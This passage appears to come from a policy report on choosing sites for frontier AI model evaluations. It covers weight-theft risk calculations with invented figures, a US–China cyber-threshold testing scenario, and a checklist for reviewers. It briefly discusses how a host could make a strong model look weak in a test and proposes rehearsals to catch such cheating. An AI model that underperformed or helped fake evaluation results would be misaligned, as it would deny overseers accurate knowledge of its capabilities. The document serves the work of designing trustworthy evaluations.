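The figures in this comparison are invented. Suppose that moving the test to the research centre raises the chance that someone steals the weights by 0.1 percentage points, and that a theft would cost $10 billion. The expected cost of the move is then $10 million. Suppose also that the deeper access raises the chance of catching a $1 billion harm by two percentage points, which is worth $20 million. The move then has an expected net benefit of $10 million.

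The two sites tie when the expected cost of theft equals the value of the deeper access:

extra theft risk = (0.02 × $1 billion) ÷ $10 billion = 0.2%

Above 0.2%, the shallower test on the developer's premises is the better choice.

The deeper access is worth $20 million only if the harm would certainly happen if nobody caught the problem, and catching it would prevent the harm completely. If the chance of harm were only 50%, the access would be worth $10 million and the break-even point would fall to 0.1%, which is the risk assumed here. The loss from theft could also exceed $10 billion if criminals used the stolen model.

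Nobody can measure the risk of theft to a tenth of a percent, so a planner could first use RAND's security levels to reject any outside site with weaker defences than the developer's, and do the calculation only for sites that pass. Approving the recipients of a model isn't enough to protect it. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. Hurel and colleagues recount that the full model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had not restricted access to the copies it distributed, so the case is weak evidence about the risk at a guarded research centre.

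The cost and the benefit also fall on different people. The company and its shareholders would bear most of the loss from theft, while the public would suffer most of the harm that a better test might prevent. The company pays for that harm only if a court or a law makes it pay. If it expected to pay for a tenth of the harm, it would see a benefit of $2 million and a cost of $10 million, and refuse to use the research centre. It would agree only if it expected to pay for more than half.

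The nonprofit has the opposite bias. It wouldn't bear most of the loss from theft, and deeper access would help its research and reputation. It might therefore ask for the research centre even if the extra theft risk were 1%, which would make the expected loss $100 million.

A public body responsible for both kinds of loss should therefore make the final decision, after hearing from the company and the nonprofit. An agency that wants to use the model would be a poor judge. The European Commission has part of this role under Article 92 of the AI Act, though RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that developers are reluctant to give the Commission's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

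Where no suitable body exists, a public fund could pay the company to accept the extra risk. With the invented figures, any payment between $10 million and $20 million would leave the company and the public better off. Insurance could serve the same purpose if insurers were willing to cover the theft of weights. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. That would make such cover easier to price.

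### Case C: two rivals and one threshold

The United States and China have no agreed cyber threshold for AI models today. Suppose they set one at breaking into a simulated company network in at least half of the runs, and each wants to know whether the other's model reaches it.

Each country would expose a model's weights and the design of its test networks. The result is also sensitive, because a rival could learn from a pass what it might face. During the test, the model might discover an unknown flaw in real software that both countries' spies would want. The agreement should require the two sides to jointly report any such flaw to the software's maker.

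Unlike the parties in cases A and B, the two governments can waive their own rules, and they would probably need to. A Chinese model that passed this test might well fall under China's draft export ban on technology for generating malicious code, and the United States might have to license what Chinese inspectors see on American soil. The agreement should contain these waivers so that an official can't block the test halfway through.

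The test requires only the model's commands and proof of which model produced them. Ordinary API access can't provide that proof. An enclave can't either, because one country would have to trust certificates from the other. Neither government is likely to send unreleased weights to the other's facilities, so the realistic options are a neutral site or paired tests in which each model stays in its own country.

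Paired tests are the first choice. Inspectors would bring their test networks to a sealed room in the host country, choose the servers at random and guard them together with the host. The weights would stay in the host country. As in the nuclear tests of 1988, each side would have a reason to treat its visitors fairly. The fallback is a neutral site in Switzerland, which would take longer to set up and would require both countries to send their weights abroad.

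A yes-or-no result is reliable only if the test is run enough times. With 20 runs, a model that succeeds in breaking in only 40% of the time would still pass by luck about one time in four. With 100 runs, that falls to about 3%. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 of computing for each run of the UK institute's hardest test. At that rate, 100 runs would cost about $17,000, which two governments could easily afford.

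The two sides should also reveal their results at the same moment, so that neither government can learn the other's result and walk out before revealing its own. They should be more suspicious of a fail than a pass, because a host can make a strong model look weak much more easily than it can make a weak one break into a network.

The inspectors could rehearse the test with two public models, one that they know passes and one that they know fails, and invite the host to fake the results by any means it likes. If they can't catch the host cheating, they shouldn't rely on a test in the host's building, and the neutral site becomes the better choice.

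### An acceptance checklist

A reviewer may have to judge a site that other people have already chosen. The reviewer should ask for five things in writing and withhold approval until the parties supply all of them:

- **Identity of the tested model.** The record should include a fingerprint of the weights, the system prompt, the safeguards and the other settings. It should also state which later changes would make the result out of date.
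- **Control of outputs.** The parties should list everything that may leave the site, cap the total for the whole test, and name whoever checks each file. If the model has tools, they should also list the addresses it can reach.
- **Publication rights.** The evaluator should be able to publish its conclusions and disclose any important redactions. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and would give the full report to its board and sometimes to regulators.
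- **Destruction of copies.** An inventory should cover weights, fine-tuned versions, backups, questions and transcripts, with a date and a witness for destroying each. Hurel and colleagues also recommend logins that expire automatically and a search for dormant accounts.
- **Incident duties.** The plan should name who can stop a run and who must warn any outsiders affected. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within an agreed number of hours. The parties should set a similar deadline for warning outsiders.
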